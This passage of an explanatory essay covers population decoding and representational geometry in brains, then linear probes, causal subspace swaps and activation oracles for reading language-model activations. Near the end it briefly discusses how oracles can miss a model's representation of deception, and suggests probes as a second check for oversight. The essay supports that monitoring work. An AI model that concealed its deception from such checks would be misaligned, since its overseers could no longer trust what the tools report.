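| 2 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

No single neuron's firing rate is enough to identify the shape. A rate of 15 in neuron 1 could mean a red triangle or a blue circle, and a rate of 15 in neuron 2 could mean a red circle or a blue triangle. Neuron 3 fires at 10 for three of the four pictures, so that rate could mean either shape. But the rates of neurons 1 and 2 add up to 20 for both circles and 40 for both triangles.

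Neuroscientists call this decoding. A program, the decoder, learns a weight for each neuron from some of the trials and then identifies the variable on other trials:

estimate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + b

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the firing rates, and a positive estimate means "triangle". Weights of 1, 1 and 0 with b = −30 give −10 for circles and 10 for triangles. Rigotti and colleagues used decoders this way to recover variables for which no single neuron was selective.

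The rates can also be used as coordinates, making each picture a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The arrangement of these points is the population's representational geometry. For neurons 1 and 2, the four pictures lie at the corners of a square, tilted so that neither shape nor colour lines up with either neuron's axis.

This geometry lets a decoder generalise. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a test in which researchers train a decoder to tell circles from triangles using only red pictures, then try it on blue ones. In the table, 20 means a circle and 40 means a triangle for both colours, so a decoder trained on the red pictures also works on the blue ones.

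Separating "red triangle or blue circle" from the other two pictures is another exclusive-or problem, so no weighted sum of neurons 1 and 2 can solve it. Adding neuron 3 makes the separation possible by lifting one corner of the square off the plane. The rate of neuron 1 minus twice the rate of neuron 3 is −5 for the red triangle and the blue circle, and −15 for the other two pictures. The lifted corner distorts the square, but not enough to stop the shape decoder from generalising. If the decoder weighted all three neurons equally and was trained on blue pictures, the weighted sums would be 30 for the circle and 60 for the triangle, so its threshold would be 45. The red circle gives 30 and the red triangle 50, so the decoder would classify both correctly.

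### A rule that changed without warning

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, looked for this combination of properties in 1,378 neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images but not for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without a signal. The monkeys seemed to understand that the rules belonged together, because after encountering the new rule for one image, they did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen since the change.

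Each set of rules is a context, so four images and two contexts make eight kinds of trial. There are 35 ways to divide these eight into two equal groups. Three of those ways correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action, and most of the rest have no obvious meaning.

Just before an image appeared, the neurons still carried information about the previous trial. Decoders could make most of the 35 divisions. Their average accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the hippocampus and two prefrontal regions, higher than a perfectly regular arrangement of the points would allow. For the harder test, Bernardi and colleagues trained the decoder on some kinds of trial and tested it on others. Very few divisions passed. Context and reward passed in all three regions, and action passed in the two prefrontal ones. The geometry therefore resembled the distorted square, which supports both separation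 and generalisation.

The two tests gave different results after the image appeared. In one of the prefrontal regions, a decoder trained on every kind of trial identified the context with an accuracy of about 0.9, but decoders tested on kinds of trial left out of their training performed at chance. Someone who saw only the first result might label the population "context", although its activity had no common pattern for context across the images.

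When the monkeys made mistakes, the generalisation score for context fell significantly in every region, by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly, and Bernardi and colleagues conclude that performance is related to the geometry instead. But in the prefrontal regions ordinary accuracy fell by nearly as much (0.05 and 0.06), and the uncertainty was about three times as large as for the generalisation score. The data link generalisation to correct choices, but they don't show that ordinary decoding is unrelated to them.

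Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. Decoders trained on the network's last hidden layer could make all 35 divisions of the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96. For example, they could separate 1, 2, 5 and 8 from the rest, although the task didn't require this. Only the two divisions the network was trained on generalised significantly. Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, and generalisation is better evidence.

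A decoder can generalise to a new case but with its answers reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. When tested on the position of prey the person had chosen to pursue, it scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. For prey the person had not chosen, it scored 0.32, so reversing its answers would have given 0.68. A direction labeled "left" based on chosen prey would therefore mean "right" for unchosen prey.

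### Does it matter which neuron does what?

Rotating the square until shape and colour each ran along one neuron's axis would make both neurons easy to label. But as with the rotated patterns for years and fruit, weighted sums can recover both variables with or without the rotation, so geometry alone can't distinguish a population of pure neurons from one of linear mixtures. If only geometry mattered, the choice of axes would be arbitrary, and there would be no reason to expect the same axes in different brains.

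Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes defined by single units are arbitrary. They found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs, and between brains and networks that processed the same kind of input. The axes also had advantages such as fewer active neurons and less wiring to later neurons. This is the best reply to the view that tuning doesn't matter, and it suggests that labels for single units can capture something that population methods ignore. But consistent axes could still be hard to put into words.

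Some populations also contain repeatable cell types. Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, analysed 20,000 neurons in the frontal cortex of mice that made decisions based on touch. They found response profiles that recurred from mouse to mouse, with distinct groups of neurons for the stimulus, the choice and the action. The large survey by Posani and colleagues found few clear types outside the primary sensory areas, but it used different tasks and analyses. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, provide a program that checks for types by grouping the neurons twice, once without reference to any variable and once by the variables they encode, and measuring how well the groupings agree.

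Single neurons and populations often show the same change. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned that one pair of colours (blue and green) signalled two contexts, and that a second pair (pink and khaki) signalled the same two. At first, a neuron's preference for one context with the first pair did not predict its preference with the second. After learning, the two preferences had a correlation of 0.37. A decoder trained to identify context from population activity with one pair also worked on the other, so either analysis could have revealed the change.

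Groups of neurons with different tuning can have similar geometry, so a group's geometry alone may not show how its individual neurons are tuned. *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* describes simulations of neurons that combine the direction of a reach with the motion of its target. Groups of 300 simulated neurons had different geometries depending on how each neuron combined the two. One way of combining them produced a geometry much like that of the real recordings, but so did an equal mixture of all three ways that the researchers tried.

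Population methods have the clearer advantage when many neurons change together. The face cells that Shi and colleagues recorded switched from detecting faces to telling them apart, and the switch was coordinated across the population. Labeling the cells individually would take two labels each and would still leave out this coordination.

### Sixteen neurons with similar labels

Researchers who study artificial networks call this kind of decoder a linear probe. They collect activations for texts with and without a concept, and train the weights to tell the two apart. Huang and colleagues used probes to test whether several of GPT-2 XL's neurons match a label better than one does. For each of their 300 high-scoring labels, they took the neurons in the layer whose labels were closest in meaning, and trained a probe to predict from them whether an input fitted the label. They did the same with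 randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Number of neurons | Similar labels | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Reading neurons together helped groups with suitable labels, but it helped random groups much more. Sixteen random neurons did better than four with suitable labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two kinds of group shrank because the first few neurons already included most of the relevant ones. Another interpretation is that once a probe can learn its own weights, the labels add little information about which neurons to read. If half the test inputs fitted a label, a probe that always predicted a match would get an F1 of 0.67, so the scores for 16 neurons may also be less impressive than they look.

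The improvement in random groups could come from a few informative neurons rather than from information spread over many. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) describes the same pattern in brain recordings. When researchers average over random samples of neurons, the information rises steadily with sample size, even though a small subset may carry nearly all of it, because larger samples are more likely to include those neurons. If one neuron in ten is informative, a random group of 16 has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one that is. Finding and labeling the few informative neurons might then work as well as describing the group.

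Groups also give researchers far more freedom. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 16 of them, even before assigning weights. With all 6,400 neurons and no more than 6,401 texts, a linear probe can usually match any set of yes-or-no answers perfectly, including random ones. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only on texts it wasn't trained on, and comparing it with the accuracy of probes trained on arbitrary categories helps to show whether the concept is special.

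Probes and other studies of geometry may also misrepresent what a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that networks can represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. A concept may therefore dominate the geometry because it is simple, while a complex feature that the network needs just as much is barely visible.

### Swapping one direction between two inputs

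A probe finds information that a network encodes, whether or not that information affects the output. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues searched for a subspace, meaning one or more directions in the combined activity of a layer's units, that carries a particular variable. They selected the subspace by intervening on the activity and measuring the effect on the output.

The first two neurons in the table of shapes show why directions can work where single neurons fail. Suppose they belong to an artificial network processing a red circle, with activations (5, 15), and a researcher wants to change only the shape, using activations from a blue triangle, (25, 15). Replacing neuron 1's activation gives (25, 15), which changes the colour as well. Replacing neuron 2's activation changes nothing, because both pictures give it 15. But the researcher can combine the sum of the triangle's activations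 (40) with the difference between the circle's activations (−10). This gives (15, 25), the activations for a red triangle.

In a real network, nobody knows the right direction beforehand, so researchers start with an arbitrary one. They swap the activity along it between many pairs of inputs and check whether the output changes as it should. They then adjust the direction through training, without changing the network, until the swaps work as often as possible. If the direction still works on new inputs, this gives causal evidence for a label such as "shape", which no probe can provide.

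The search can still be misled. Suppose neuron A's activation is −1 for circles and 1 for triangles, but later layers ignore it. Neuron B's activation is always 0, but if it were 1, later layers would output "triangle". A researcher runs the network on a circle, replaces the sum of A and B with its value for a triangle, and keeps their difference the same. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the network outputs "triangle", even though it normally uses neither neuron to recognise shapes. One way to catch this is to check whether the swap gives any neuron a value it never takes on ordinary inputs.

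### Asking another model what the activations contain

Probes and subspace searches both require a researcher to name a concept first, so they can't reveal one that nobody thought of. A newer approach trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) traces this approach to LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Earlier models of this kind were trained for narrow tasks, such as labeling the features of a sparse autoencoder or describing what a model has inferred about its user. Activation oracles are trained on a wider range of questions, with the aim that they can also answer questions quite unlike those in their training.

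*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, a program inserts the original model's activations on one token of its text, and the oracle then writes an answer.

A version of the oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. It trained on 288,000 examples. Three eighths were about the user, and in another three eighths the oracle had to predict the context of web text. In most of the rest, it had to predict Qwen's response. These predictions are easy to grade because the trainers know what Qwen wrote.

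An oracle's correct answer may reveal little about the model under study. If the activations come from a passage about the Eiffel Tower, an oracle could infer the topic and answer "France" from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by giving the answering model the original text instead of the activations. On some tasks, the activations provided nothing that the answering model couldn't get from the text. Success on those tasks therefore doesn't show that a method reads a model's internal state.

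*Activation Oracles* includes a harder test, in which the oracle must describe information that is in the activations but not in the text. Some of the models had learned this information in additional training, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from such models. The experimenters can check the oracle's answers because they know what they taught the models, but they can't do this for information that nobody deliberately put there.

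Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that oracles had blind spots for particular concepts after further training. It distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to describe it. A model may therefore represent deception even if an oracle doesn't mention it, so a probe for deception would be a useful second check.

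Vague answers are another problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The testers thought this was partly because the oracles hadn't been trained to express confidence that matches their accuracy. Another group reduced invented answers by having the oracle answer several times and keeping only answers on which enough of the attempts agreed. This removes random mistakes, but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

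Asking an oracle for a confidence rating may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* cites work by Yuan and colleagues on language models in general, which found that a linear probe of a model's activations could predict whether its answer was correct, while its stated confidence was almost useless. If the same is true of oracles, researchers may need to probe an oracle's activations to know when to trust its answers.

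A label for a single unit is easier to test than an oracle's answer. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" predicts when a neuron will be active in any new text, so any text could show that the label is wrong. An oracle's answer, such as "The model thinks the user is a nurse", concerns one set of activations and doesn't predict the value of any particular unit. To test it, a researcher has to work out what it implies, such as which words the model would use next, and then change the activations to see whether those words change.
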